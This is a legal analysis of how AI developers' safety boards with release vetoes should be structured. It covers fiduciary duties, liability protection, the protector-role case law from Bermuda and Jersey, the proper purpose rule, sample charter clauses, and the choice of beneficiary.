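Company law starts from a presumption much closer to the landlord's. Investors bargain for vetoes to protect themselves, and Delaware judges generally let them use those vetoes that way. A clear example is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Superior Vision Services, Inc. v. ReliaStar Life Insurance Company* (2006), in which ReliaStar owned 44% of Superior Vision's stock. According to Quimbee's *Superior Vision Services, Inc. v. ReliaStar Life Insurance Company*, the company's agreements with investors barred dividends unless holders of two-thirds of the relevant stock waived the restriction. The other investors could reach at most 56%, so they could not waive it without ReliaStar.

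ReliaStar refused, and the company sued, alleging that ReliaStar had a fiduciary duty to consent. The court disagreed. According to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Holds Dividends May Not Be Forced* (2006), the outcome depended on whether ReliaStar had actual control over the board of directors, and the power to block one kind of payment was not enough.

A veto may still contribute to control when its holder has other leverage. Less than three months earlier, the same court had refused to dismiss a complaint against Cox Communications in *Williamson v. Cox*. The plaintiff alleged that two cable companies could block board decisions at an internet business that also depended on them for customers. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Holds Veto Power May Constitute Control* describes the decision as the first Delaware ruling that a power to veto a transaction may amount to control, but warns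 that the facts were probably unique. A safety board with a veto and no other leverage looks more like ReliaStar. If the board also supplied the developer's money or computing power, a court might find that it had control.

The law on controlling stockholders does not apply to a safety board that owns no stock, and the board's veto would resemble an ordinary contractual right. The charter therefore has to impose fiduciary duties expressly, particularly if the board exists only by contract with the developer. A court might find the same duties under the general test of whether someone has undertaken to act for others, but members should not have to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether they owe them.

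### When control creates duties

Someone who controls a Delaware company owes fiduciary duties, though lighter ones than a director's. The Court of Chancery applied these duties to a stockholder's votes in *Sears Hometown* (2024). Edward Lampert controlled a retailer whose independent directors were planning a liquidation that he believed would destroy value, so he used his votes to change the bylaws and remove two directors. The court held that a controller who votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. A controller who only votes against a change, or declines to sell shares, does not owe that duty.

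Lampert acted in good faith when he removed the directors, and the court upheld the removal. He then bought out the minority shareholders in a deal the court found unfair, and he was liable for about $18 million.

Under this distinction, direct and indirect vetoes may carry different duties. A stockholder that refuses consent to a change leaves things as they are, so *Sears Hometown* would probably impose no duty on the refusal. A trust that can stop a release only by replacing directors has to change the board, which triggers the duty. Lampert could also argue that he was protecting the value of everyone's shares, whereas trustees who replaced directors to delay a profitable model would know that stockholders might lose $100 million a week. In a public benefit corporation, the trustees could reply that stockholders accepted the company's mission when they invested. No Delaware court appears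 to have decided whether that reply defeats a claim of intentional harm, so the certificate of incorporation should address the question.

*Control and Its Discontents* (2025) criticizes *Sears Hometown*, arguing that controllers should not be fiduciaries when they act as shareholders and that courts should usually defer to market forces and a company's own safeguards. It would keep strict review for transactions such as buyouts of minority shareholders, and apply an intermediate standard if a controller has plausibly distorted the board's process. The argument is weaker for a mission trust. An ordinary controller who damages the company loses money on its own shares, but Anthropic's trust holds stock with no economic rights, so its trustees have no comparable financial incentive to be careful.

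Whether such a trust counts as a controlling stockholder depends largely on section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state amended in March 2025 to define the term. A person qualifies by holding a majority of the votes for directors, or of the votes that elect directors who command a majority on the board. A person also qualifies by having the right to choose nominees who make up a board majority. Otherwise, the person needs at least a third of the voting power and enough managerial authority to make the position equivalent to majority control.

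Anthropic's trust probably meets this definition. It holds the only share that elects four of the seven directors, and those four are a majority if each director has one vote. The trust would still qualify if it left a seat empty, because the test depends on voting power and rights, not on how many directors are in office. The OpenAI Foundation more clearly meets the definition because it appoints all the company's directors.

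Being labeled a controlling stockholder has modest consequences for a trust with no financial stake. Section 144 mainly offers ways to protect deals from challenge when a controller receives a benefit that other stockholders do not share, and a decision to replace directors over safety is rarely such a deal. The 2025 amendments also bar damages against controlling stockholders for breaches of the duty of care, so the gross negligence part of *Sears Hometown* no longer exposes them to damages. They can still be liable for disloyalty and bad faith. Trustees also owe separate duties under trust law, which the corporation statute does not remove.

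### Exculpation, indemnity and insurance

If board members are fiduciaries, how much they must pay for a mistake also depends on exculpation, indemnity and insurance. An exculpation clause removes a member's liability for some breaches. An indemnity requires someone else, usually the developer, to pay the member's damages and legal costs. Insurance covers them up to a limit. An improper decision remains improper under all three, and a court may still set it aside or remove the member.

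A trust deed cannot remove all of a trustee's duties. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal considered a clause that excused a trustee from liability for any loss not caused by its own "actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett upheld the clause, even for gross negligence, but held that a trust has an irreducible core of obligations, which requires trustees to act honestly and in good faith for the benefit of the beneficiaries. If the beneficiaries could not enforce even that duty, there would be no trust. A trustee is dishonest in this sense if it deliberately acts against their interests or does not care whether an act harms them.

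American states differ on how much misconduct a trust's terms can excuse. Under *Exculpation of trustee* in the Arizona Revised Statutes, a clause cannot excuse bad faith or "reckless indifference to the purposes of the trust". Delaware allows much more. Section 3303(a) of the Delaware Code forbids exculpation or indemnity only for a fiduciary's own wilful misconduct, defined as intentional wrongdoing and not "mere negligence, gross negligence or recklessness". The wrongdoing must be malicious, or designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage.

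A member might approve a release without opening the test report because she is on holiday and does not care what is in it. An Arizona clause probably could not protect her, and *Armitage* would not protect her either if she was truly indifferent to the harm. A Delaware clause could excuse her completely, since she was not malicious and sought no advantage. The drafter of a Delaware charter can adopt the stricter standard by excluding reckless indifference to the mission from the clause's protection.

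Members should not write their own protection without independent advice. Under Arizona's 2010 text, an exculpation clause that the trustee drafted is invalid unless the trustee proves it fair. An AI developer's lawyers will often draft the charter instead, but they may protect members who approve releases better than members who refuse them.

### How liability can tilt a vote

Unequal liability can change a board member's decision even when she is honest and careful. Suppose she believes that refusing a release carries a 2% chance of a successful $10 million claim by the developer, while approving it carries almost no such risk. Her expected loss from refusing is $200,000. This difference in risk is plausible because the developer knows what each week of delay costs and can afford to sue, whereas people the model later injures may be unable to trace their losses to the board or bring a claim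 at all.

Her own values also affect the choice. Suppose she would give up $900,000 of her own money to avoid approving a model that causes serious harm, and $100,000 to avoid blocking a safe one. Write *p* for the chance that the model causes serious harm and *L* for the extra expected liability from refusing. She refuses when:

900,000 × *p* > 100,000 × (1 − *p*) + *L*

If there is no difference in liability, *L* is zero and she refuses any model with more than a 10% chance of serious harm. If *L* is $200,000, she refuses only models with more than a 30% chance. She would then vote for a model with a 20% chance, although her opinion of it has not changed.

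| Arrangement | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of approving | Risk above which she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $200,000 | Almost none | 30% |
| Insurance for the first $5 million of the claim | $100,000 | Almost none | 20% |
| Equal liability for either decision | $200,000 | $200,000 | 10% |
| Full protection for either decision | None | None | 10% |

The calculation probably understates the effect, because it assumes she is indifferent to risk. Most people cannot pay $10 million, and would fear a small chance of bankruptcy more than a certain bill for $200,000. Even a claim that fails can take years and cost a great deal to defend. Liability could also make members too ready to refuse, if regulators or victims could easily sue them for approving a harmful model but nobody could sue them for refusing a safe one.

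Symmetrical protection corrects both problems. The exculpation clause and indemnity should cover giving consent, refusing it, attaching conditions to it and taking time to decide, on the same terms. The protection should not be limited to "actions approved by the board", because a refusal may not count as one. The clause and the indemnity should also exclude the same misconduct, so that a member loses protection whether she refuses consent to benefit her shares in a rival or gives it in return for a job.

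The indemnity also has to work when the developer sues a member over a refusal, since the developer then has reason to delay paying her lawyers. The charter should require the developer to pay defence costs as they arise, and preferably to place money in advance with someone it does not control. Insurance policies for company directors often exclude claims by one insured party against another. If the developer and the board share a policy, that exclusion could remove cover for a claim by the developer, which is the claim members fear most. Members also need cover after they leave, since a claim may arrive years later.

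This protection costs little compared with the money at stake in the decisions it affects. If all five members faced separate claims like the one in the example, their expected losses would total $1 million. A delay that costs the developer $100 million a week costs that much in less than two hours.

### Strict liability and willing members

Full protection for honest mistakes may lead members to take less care. A charter could instead make them strictly liable, so that they pay whenever a decision turns out badly, even if they were careful. Fiduciary law already imposes strict liability for secret profits, because a fiduciary can avoid it by not taking the money. But a board member cannot avoid every bad outcome. A careful member may have good reasons to approve a model with a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and would be liable if that harm occurred.

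Strict liability would also change who serves. A member paid $100,000 a year would be foolish to accept an expected loss of $200,000 on a single decision. Equal liability for approvals would restore her 10% threshold in the example, but she would face the loss whichever way she voted. Those still willing to join might have few assets to lose, or might underestimate the risk. If the developer fully insured members to attract better candidates, liability would give them little reason to be careful.

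The evidence on recruitment is mostly the judgement of experienced lawyers. In the Bermuda case on protectors, most of the deeds gave protectors no indemnity. The trial judge, Kawaley, thought that professionals would usually refuse to make substantive decisions without one, and treated its absence as a sign that the protectors had a limited role. The Privy Council gave the point no weight on appeal. The protectors were paid professional companies that had accepted office anyway, so the lack of an indemnity does not deter everyone.

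A settlor may ask a doctor to decide whether a beneficiary is sober enough to receive money. Under section 8(b) of the 2017 Act, the doctor has no duty or liability under the Act for that decision unless the deed provides otherwise. Morley and Sitkoff explain that doctors might refuse the appointment without this exemption. An AI developer might want a similar exemption for the technical experts on its board, but the comparison is weak. Doctors remain subject to their profession's rules, while the people who evaluate AI models have no equivalent licensing body, so exempting them from fiduciary duty could leave them answerable to nobody.

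The better compromise is to keep the duty but limit the damages. Members would owe the full duty of loyalty and a written standard of care, repay any improper profit, and pay damages only for dishonesty, bad faith or reckless indifference to the mission. Careless members could still lose their seats. A legislature that creates a safety board can give it comparable protection by statute, as the UK Parliament did for its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The authority is generally immune from damages for what it does or fails to do as a regulator, unless it acts in bad faith or unlawfully breaches human rights.

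## Deciding what the board may weigh when it refuses consent

Suppose a developer's new model passes every test in the company's safety policy, but three of its five safety board members think the model is too dangerous to release. As fiduciaries, they may not refuse consent for their own benefit. It is less clear whether they may refuse because they disagree with the managers, since the usual veto clause gives no guidance.

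Trust lawyers argued for years about the same gap in trust deeds. Some thought the protector should only check whether the trustees' proposal is lawful and rational, and consent if it is. Others thought the protector could also refuse a lawful proposal on its merits. In March 2026, the Privy Council decided in *A v C*, the dispute over the Bermuda family trusts, that deeds in the usual form give the protector this wider role.

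### The dispute in *A v C*

Mr X, as the judgment calls him, and his relatives began creating the trusts in the 1950s. The trusts now mainly benefit two branches of the family, A's and B's. In 2017 the trustees proposed to divide the whole fortune, worth billions of pounds, between the branches, with a starting point of two-thirds for A's and one-third for B's. Parts of the plan needed the protectors' consent because the deeds required it for capital payments and for dealings with the trusts' large shareholding in one company.

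The protectors were inclined to refuse, for three reasons. They could not tell whether the trustees meant the division to be revocable. They feared that the shares would lose value unless the new owners agreed to vote together and to offer shares to each other before selling to outsiders. They also thought the division was unfair. All three objections are consistent with the trustees acting lawfully.

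In October 2020 a Bermuda judge, Kawaley, approved the preliminary plan as, in principle, a proper use of the trustees' powers. If the protectors could check only for legality, they would have had little left to object to, so the trustees asked the court whether the protectors' role was limited to that check or was wider. B's branch argued for the wider role and A's for the narrow one, while the trustees and protectors stayed neutral.

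Kawaley conceded that the wording at first sight favoured the wider role but chose the narrow one, and the Bermuda Court of Appeal agreed in 2023. Both courts regarded the protectors' power as secondary to the trustees' job of running the trusts. Mishcon de Reya's *Guardian or governor* explains that, in the appeal court's view, a protector with independent discretion would be the ultimate decision-maker rather than a watchdog. The judges also expected that two sets of professionals would duplicate work, adding cost and delay, and that nobody could break the deadlock if they reached different but reasonable conclusions. Under the narrow role, a court could end any dispute by ruling on whether the trustees' plan was lawful.

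One weakness of the narrow role is that trustees can already ask a court to check whether a plan is lawful, so it is not obvious what a protector adds. *Protectors Powers* (Cooper, 2021) reports that Kawaley accepted the reply that a protector gives beneficiaries a cheaper and quicker check than a court. Kawaley also thought protectors could carry messages between beneficiaries and remote trustees. These benefits are real but rather modest for an office with a veto over billions of pounds.

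### Why the Privy Council reversed the decision

The five judges of the Privy Council were unanimous. Briggs and Richards, who wrote the judgment, asked what limits the deed placed on the protectors when read in context and together with the general law. They did not assume that the settlor must have had one of the two roles in mind.

A bare veto carries at most a duty of good faith. Because these protectors were fiduciaries, they also owed the usual duties of loyalty and proper purpose, and probably a professional duty of care. The judges found no further limits. A protector can meet all these duties and still refuse a lawful plan that it honestly considers bad for the beneficiaries.

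Counsel for A's branch argued that the protectors' narrow role followed from their fiduciary status. He said that beneficiaries can demand only that trustees act lawfully, so a protector who guards their rights need only check for lawfulness. The judges answered that the beneficiaries' rights come from the whole structure the settlor created, including the protectors.

He also argued that protectors owe their duty to the beneficiaries as a group, which would prevent them from judging a payment that favours some members over others. But everyone in the case agreed that a settlor could expressly grant the wider role, and if his argument were right, no protector could ever perform it. The judges held that a fiduciary's duty depends on the function they have agreed to perform, not the other way round. The same reasoning should help a safety board, since almost any release benefits some people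 and puts others at risk. A general duty to the public would not stop the board from judging that trade-off if the charter gives it the job.

The rest of the deed supported the wider role. It required consent only for a few important acts, whereas a settlor worried about illegality would probably have wanted a check on everything the trustees did. It did not require the protectors to be lawyers. It also let them give up their veto, which would be odd if their job was to detect breaches of trust.

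On duplication and delay, the judges had no evidence of how the wider role worked in practice. They expected little delay if trustees consulted protectors while developing a plan, and thought any extra cost would be small compared with the size of these trusts. They accepted that deadlock was possible, but held that the settlor had deliberately built that possibility into the structure. They also refused to imply a term imposing the narrow role, because the trusts could work without it and it was not so obvious that it went without saying.

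The decision sets a default, so a settlor who wants the narrow role can still write it into the deed. It does not bind a Delaware judge interpreting an AI developer's charter. But its reasoning depends mostly on ordinary principles for reading legal documents, and a Delaware judge might well also ask which words oblige the board to consent. Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector*, from a law firm that acted on the losing side, warns that courts may enforce a document's wording even if the result is profoundly impractical. A founder who wants the board to act only as a compliance check should therefore not expect a court to read that limit into the charter.

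### Refusing a plan without dictating another

A Jersey court had already chosen the wider role in 2021, in *Piedmont*, and also considered how a protector should use that role. In November 2019, the trustees of two family trusts asked a professional protector to consent to their plan to distribute all the assets. According to *Jersey Court declines to follow Bermuda Court on the role of protectors* (2021), by Bedell Cristin, the firm whose lawyer represented the protector, the plan departed from a letter of wishes and the protector wanted to know why. For about a year the trustees declined to give detailed reasons. In January 2021 they produced a slightly different plan with a full explanation, and the protector consented.

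Some beneficiaries preferred the first plan and argued that the protector should have approved it because a reasonable trustee could have made it. Sir Michael Birt, who gave the court's judgment, disagreed. Settlors often choose an old friend or adviser as protector, and he thought they would be unlikely to do so if the job was to assess whether decisions were rational, since a legal qualification would be more useful for that. Under the narrow role, a protector would be "helpless" against any rational decision, however wrong he thought it was.

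Birt also limited the wider role. The trustee makes the decision, and the protector decides only whether to consent. A protector who announces that he will accept just one outcome has taken over the trustee's job and misused the veto. Protectors may often have to approve a plan that benefits the beneficiaries even though they would have chosen a better one. Birt encouraged the two sides to discuss their concerns and look for a plan both could accept.

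The same limit would apply to the safety board in the example. Suppose its members want to release the model only to a hundred vetted customers, while the managers propose a full release with close monitoring. The members should consent if they believe monitoring reduces the risk to an acceptable level, even though they prefer their own plan, but they may refuse if they believe it does not.

*A v C* leaves the exact boundary uncertain. Briggs and Richards quoted Birt's guidance and repeated that both sides must seek common ground, but they did not explain how a protector should work through a decision. Macfarlanes asks how a protector should identify the range of acceptable plans, and when seeking common ground becomes holding the trustee to ransom. A charter can answer the first question by stating the level of risk the board may accept. The answer to the second depends largely on the veto's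 purpose.

### The proper purpose rule

A board with a wider role may judge the merits of a proposal, but under the proper purpose rule it may still use the veto only for the purposes for which the founder granted it. Two cases, one about a family trust and one about a company, show how strictly British judges apply the rule.

The brothers in the trust case, YC and YT Wang, had built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest businesses. They set up two Bermuda trusts on the same day in May 2001. A family trust for their children and later descendants received company shares worth about $90 million. A purpose trust, meant to support the business and various public causes, received shares worth about $567 million. Four years later, the family trust's trustee added the purpose trust as a beneficiary, removed every family member, and transferred the whole fund to the purpose trust.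 The brothers approved because their children were going to inherit a great deal anyway.

The deed seemed to permit all of this, since it allowed the trustee to add or exclude "any person" as a beneficiary and described the trustee's discretion as "absolute and unfettered". Richards (2022), in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong*, nevertheless held for a unanimous Privy Council that the transfer was void. The wording set the scope of the power, but the trustee could use it only to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries. It might have added a beneficiary's husband or wife, for example, but it could not use the power to take everything from the family.

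Richards identified the purpose by reading the whole deed in light of the circumstances in which the brothers made it. They had deliberately created two trusts with different aims on the same day, which strongly suggested that the family trust was meant to benefit the family. Later wishes could guide the trustee in using its powers, but could not change what the powers were for. The trustee's good faith did not make the transfer valid.

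A safety board's charter needs a written purpose for the same reasons. Even if the charter gives the board "sole and absolute discretion", *Grand View* suggests that its members cannot refuse for just any reason they sincerely believe in. If the charter states no purpose, a judge will have to infer one from its other terms and from documents of the same period. Neither board members nor executives should be able to widen or narrow the veto through later statements, such as a chief executive telling reporters five years later that the board was only ever meant to stop biological weapons.

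The company case concerned JKX, an oil and gas company listed in London. Its directors believed two shareholders, who together held 39% of the shares, were secretly cooperating to take control cheaply. JKX's rules let the directors demand information about who had an interest in its shares, and suspend the votes of anyone who failed to answer properly. The directors asked, decided the answers were inadequate, and suspended both shareholders' votes six days before the annual meeting. The trial judge found that most of the directors who took part mainly wanted to get the company's resolutions passed, and honestly believed this would benefit the company.

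The UK Supreme Court held that the suspension was improper. In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc*, Sumption (2015) identified three purposes of the power to suspend: to press shareholders to answer requests for information, to protect the company from making decisions without that information, and to penalise shareholders who withheld it. The directors could not use the power to gain an advantage in a fight over control, even against shareholders who might have deserved it.

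The test depends on what the decision-makers actually had in mind. Sumption accepted that directors may foresee, and even welcome, a side effect of a proper decision. A board member who blocks a model because it could help someone make a pathogen does nothing wrong by being pleased that the delay also saves jobs.

The question is harder when directors act for both proper and improper purposes. Sumption favoured letting a decision stand if the directors would have made it without the improper purpose. Only one other judge fully joined this part of the judgment, and the remaining three left the point for a later case. The more established test is whether the main purpose was improper.

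The difference could decide whether a safety board's refusal is valid. Suppose consent needs three votes out of five. Two members refuse because of alarming test results, two refuse because the model will put people out of work, and one consents. If the charter does not allow the board to protect jobs, a court applying Sumption's test would ask how the two members concerned about jobs would have voted on safety alone. If they would have consented, the release would have had three votes, and the refusal was improper. If the test results would have led them to refuse anyway, the refusal stands.

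Making the veto a personal power would avoid most of these arguments, but Macfarlanes warns that there may then be no remedy if the holder misuses it. Some limits might still apply. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *IBM United Kingdom Holdings Ltd & Anor v Dalgleish & Ors* explains that, in British pension law, employers owe a duty that restricts even an "apparently unfettered" discretion they do not hold as fiduciaries. A House of Lords judgment on a National Grid pension scheme describes the duty as barring employers from using their powers for a collateral purpose. But the duty comes from the relationship between employer and employee, so a developer could not count on a court to extend it to a safety board.

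### Checking a policy or judging a risk

A safety board with a narrow role would check whether the developer followed its own safety policy, whether the release was lawful, and whether a reasonable developer could have made the same decision. A board with a wider role would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI's safety committee has something like the wider role, because the company's risk thresholds do not bind the committee.

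Suppose the developer's policy allows a release if testers try 1,000 times to get useful help with a biological weapon and never succeed, and all 1,000 attempts fail. A narrow-role board would then have to consent, unless no reasonable developer would rely on the test.

A wider-role board could consider which success rates the test leaves possible. If the true rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 failures would still happen about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't confidently exclude a rate that high. If people made 100,000 similar attempts after the release, about 300 could succeed. The managers might reasonably reply that very few of those people could do anything with the answer. The board could rationally accept that reply or refuse consent.

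The duplication that worried the Bermuda judges is part of what a founder wants from a safety board. If managers miss one dangerous model in ten, and the board independently misses one in five, both miss only one in fifty. The benefit shrinks if the board relies on the managers' report, because it will then tend to repeat their mistakes. The board will also sometimes block a safe model and deny the public whatever good it would have done.

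Under the narrow role, managers know in advance what they have to show, and investors can estimate the chance of a refusal. Board members with strong political views also have less room to act on them. A compliance check is well suited to catching managers who skip a test because a rival is about to launch.

The main weakness of the narrow role is that the developer writes the policy. If managers can raise a risk threshold just before requesting consent, the board may have to approve a release that the old threshold would have required it to refuse. A charter that adopts this role should fix the policy at one version and require the board's consent to any change. The board then needs a wider role for policy changes, since it can't judge a new threshold by asking whether the developer complied with it. The policy should also set measurable limits, because if it permits any release whose risk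 is "acceptable", the board still has to judge the merits.

A founder can also use both roles, so that the board could have the wider one for the first release of a more capable model and the narrow one for routine updates, where a full review would take more effort than it is worth. A safety policy can only cover the dangers its writers thought of, so the wider role seems better for a model that could cause irreversible harm, provided the charter defines the role's purpose tightly.

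### Testing a refusal against its reasons

If the charter grants the veto "to prevent releases that could cause catastrophic harm", a refusal based on a serious risk of mass casualties clearly serves that purpose. Under the wider role, the board can refuse for this reason even if the developer complied with its policy. Under the narrow role, the board would also need to find that the developer breached the policy, acted illegally or made an unreasonable decision.

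The charter determines whether members may weigh the $100 million a week against that risk. The developer's lost revenue has little to do with preventing catastrophes, so members should probably not treat it as a reason to accept the risk. Delay can also hurt the public, for instance if the model would help doctors diagnose a disease. A sensible charter would let the board weigh such public benefits and require it to disregard the developer's profits. Otherwise, two conscientious members could reach opposite decisions because they weighed different things.

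Suppose the board refuses because the model would replace 200,000 call-centre workers. Under this charter the refusal is improper, even if the members are right about the jobs and governments are doing nothing to help. Much like the JKX directors, the members have used a limited power for a broader aim that they sincerely thought was good. They would have a better case if the purpose were "the long-term benefit of humanity". A judge might still read those words narrowly if the rest of the charter dealt only with dangerous capabilities, much as the Privy Council read "any person" in the light of a family trust. A founder who wants the board to consider employment should say so in the charter.

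A refusal used as leverage is the easiest case. Suppose the members think the new model is safe but withhold consent until the developer cancels a defence contract for an older one. Both roles forbid this, even if the contract is more dangerous than the release, because the charter gave the board no veto over contracts. The position changes if the defence customer will receive the new model, since the customer's use of it would then be one of the risks of the release. A founder who worries about such contracts should add them to the list of acts that need consent.

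### Giving consent on conditions

A simple yes or no is rarely the best answer to a proposal. If the board believes a model would be safe enough with a better filter on biological questions, telling the managers so will usually save weeks. *Piedmont* supports this kind of exchange, but it would not support a board that ran the company by setting conditions on its consent.

A proper condition reduces the risk that the veto exists to control and lets the managers choose how to meet it. For example, the board could agree to consent once the developer has cut the rate of successful attacks below one in 10,000, but it should not insist on a particular supplier's filter if others would work equally well. If only one remedy will work, the board can require it and explain why it rejected the alternatives. It is not taking over the managers' job merely because they have few options left.

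The charter can also give the board more power than it would have by default under *Piedmont*. OpenAI's committee, for example, can require mitigation measures. An express power like this removes much of the doubt about whether the board may specify a remedy, but the proper purpose rule would still apply to the remedy it chooses.

Conditions that continue after the release need separate wording. Suppose the board consents on condition that the developer reports serious incidents within 24 hours, and the developer stops reporting after a month. The developer will argue that it had consent on the day of the release, which is all the clause required. The charter should state whether a breach suspends the consent, and what the developer must then do with a model that customers are already using. If the developer has published the weights, suspending consent achieves very little, so the board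 should insist on all essential conditions before publication.

### Treating deadlock as a design choice

If the managers keep proposing a release and the board keeps refusing, the model stays unreleased. A founder who fears an irreversible mistake may be content with that. In *A v C*, Briggs and Richards saw a wider-role protector's purpose as preventing major transactions that the protector considers inappropriate. On that view, a deadlock over a dangerous model shows that the veto is working.

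A deadline can turn a delay into a final decision. Macfarlanes gives the example of a vote at a shareholders' meeting. If the protector refuses consent until the meeting is over, the trustees can no longer vote, and there is no deadlock left to resolve. Most releases can go ahead later, although at $100 million a week the developer may feel short of time. A contract that the developer will lose unless it delivers the model on Friday is closer to the shareholders' vote. The board may still refuse, but its members should realise that refusal will be final.

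Deadlock is dangerous when the blocked step would reduce risk. A clause that requires consent for "any change to a released model" would cover an urgent security fix and leave a harmful model in use while the board argued. The charter should let managers withdraw a model, restrict access to it or repair a security flaw without the board's consent. They could report to the board afterwards.

Founders who want a way to end a long disagreement need to write one. Birt left open whether a court could break a damaging deadlock between a trustee and a protector, so a company cannot rely on a court to do so. But an override that lets the managers overrule the board after thirty days, for example, would reduce the veto to a power to delay a release for that long.

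### Information, expertise and written reasons

A protector can't judge a proposal without knowing why the trustee made it. Trustees can normally keep their reasons from beneficiaries, because disclosure may cause family quarrels and lawsuits. Carey Olsen's *Protectors’ powers to consent to or veto trustee decisions* explains that the *Piedmont* court said trustees should ordinarily give protectors whatever information their role requires, which often includes the trustees' reasons. If an AI developer withheld its reasons for a year, as the *Piedmont* trustees did, the delay would cost it $5.2 billion. A charter can prevent such a dispute by requiring managers to include their reasons in every request for consent.

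The board's role determines what else it needs.

| | Narrow role | Wider role |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its policy, and is the release lawful and reasonable? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| Information | The policy, the test records and the managers' reasons | The same, plus raw test results, direct access to the model and the options the managers rejected |
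| Expertise | Law and auditing, with enough technical knowledge to spot a missing or worthless test | AI evaluation, the relevant dangers (such as biology and cyber security) and decisions under uncertainty |
| Reasons for a refusal | The requirement the developer failed to meet, and the evidence | The harm the board fears, the evidence for it, why the safeguards fall short and what would change the decision |

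The wider role is expensive to perform properly. Macfarlanes expects that protectors may have to follow the same process as trustees, with their own legal advice, and suggests that many families will decide their protectors' powers are no longer worth the cost. A large AI developer can more easily afford the expense. If the founder grants a wider role but provides no technical staff, the members will have to trust the managers' account of the risk and may do little more than check compliance.

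Members should write down their reasons when they decide, not after someone sues. The trial judge in the JKX case thought it "virtually inevitable" that the directors would have suspended the votes even if they had considered only proper reasons. But the company had not argued this at trial, so he would not let it rely on the point. On a divided board, each member should record their vote and main reasons, or a court may have to guess whether an improper purpose changed the result. The board should also give reasons for consenting, because a busy member has a small incentive to approve if only refusals require a careful explanation.

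### Sample wording

A clause for the narrow role might read:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model without the Board's prior written consent. The Board shall consent if (a) the Company has complied with the Safety Policy, (b) the release is lawful, and (c) a reasonable and properly informed developer could decide to release the Covered Model. The Board shall not refuse merely because it would have made a different decision. "Safety Policy" means the policy in Schedule 1, with any changes the Board has approved in its own judgement. If the Board refuses, it shall identify in writing the requirement the Company has not met and the evidence for that finding.

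A clause for the wider role might read:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model without the Board's prior written consent. The Board shall use this power only to prevent or reduce the risk of Catastrophic Harm. It shall decide for itself whether that risk is acceptable, and may refuse even if the Company has complied with the Safety Policy and acted reasonably. It may weigh the release's benefits to the public, but not the Company's revenue or profits. It may consent on conditions that reduce the risk of Catastrophic Harm, and shall let the Company choose between equally effective ways of meeting them. If the Board refuses or imposes conditions, it shall state in writing the risk, the evidence, and what would change its decision.

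Both clauses need definitions of "release" and "Covered Model", and the second depends heavily on how "Catastrophic Harm" is defined. A founder could define it by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, which is clear but excludes a disaster just below the threshold. A general description would cover more cases but cause more disputes. Either clause should also require the Company to send the information in the table with each request for consent.

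## Deciding to whom the duties are owed

A charter that makes safety board members fiduciaries must also name whom or what they serve. This choice determines whose interests count when the board votes, and usually who can sue if members neglect those interests. The main candidates are the company, its stockholders, its founders, a stated mission, the present public, and future people.

An example can show how these options differ. Suppose managers ask the board to approve a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would kill a million people and bankrupt the developer, which is worth $200 billion. Another thirteen weeks of work on the safeguards would halve the chance of disaster, but the delay would cost the developer $1.3 billion. The model would help doctors diagnose a disease earlier, so 400 patients would die because of the delay.

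### The company and its stockholders

If the members serve the company, they should consent. Halving the risk is worth about $100 million to the developer (0.0005 × $200 billion), but the delay costs thirteen times as much. The million possible deaths affect this calculation only through lawsuits and lost customers, and the company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

The company could enforce the duty, but it acts through the directors and managers who want the release. They would have a reason to sue a member who refused consent but little reason to sue one who gave it without reading the file.

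A duty to stockholders leads to the same vote. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a Delaware case about a student lender, Cook (2026) restated the rule that directors of ordinary companies must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider other people only as a means to that end. The directors serve a stockholder as an owner of this company, so her other investments don't count. This is true even if her pension is spread across the whole economy and she might prefer the delay because a disaster would damage those investments too.

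Stockholders would be effective enforcers because they have money at stake and can sue. But the company's own directors already serve them, so a second board with the same loyalty would give outsiders almost no extra protection.

### The founders

According to Briggs and Richards, a fiduciary protector in a family trust may not put the settlor's interests before the beneficiaries'. A Jersey court has also criticised a protector who saw himself as the guardian of the settlors' wishes. A charter could still require a safety board to serve the founder, but the members would then have to find out what the founder wants now. If the founder is also the chief executive who requested the release, the members would have to consent, and the veto would be useless.

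Founders are more useful as enforcers than as beneficiaries. A 2012 text of the Delaware Code lets the settlor of a charitable or purpose trust sue to enforce it. A founder who is the settlor can hold the trustees to the trust's terms, but cannot demand that they follow a later change of mind. This right is less useful if the founder runs the developer or has died.

### Why private trusts need a beneficiary

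A founder with a mission would probably prefer the board to serve the mission itself, but the traditional law of private trusts does not allow this. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left the rest of her estate to the bishop to spend on whichever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Sir William Grant held that the trust failed and the money belonged to her next of kin. Lord Eldon upheld the decision the following year.

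The gift's purposes were wider than charity and it named no beneficiaries, so there was nobody in whose favour a court could order the bishop to perform the trust. Its wording was also so vague that a judge could hardly tell whether a particular payment broke the terms, and a trustee whom nobody can hold to the terms in practice owns the property.

An AI developer's mission can have both defects. "The long-term benefit of humanity", for example, gives no particular person a claim and is not much more precise than "benevolence and liberality".

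### Charities and purpose trusts

Charities are exempt from the rule because a public official can enforce them. In England the Crown protects charitable property, and the attorney general sues on the Crown's behalf. Judges also try hard to uphold charitable gifts, and can often apply the money to a similar purpose if the original one fails. The exemption applies only when the purposes are exclusively charitable, so a developer that pays returns to investors cannot itself be a charity, although a nonprofit can control such a developer.

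Purpose-trust statutes extend the exemption to noncharitable aims. Under section 3556 of the Delaware Code, *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a trust is valid for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", even without an identifiable beneficiary. In place of a beneficiary, the trust's terms appoint an enforcer to hold the trustees to the purpose. If nobody is willing and able to serve, the court can appoint someone.

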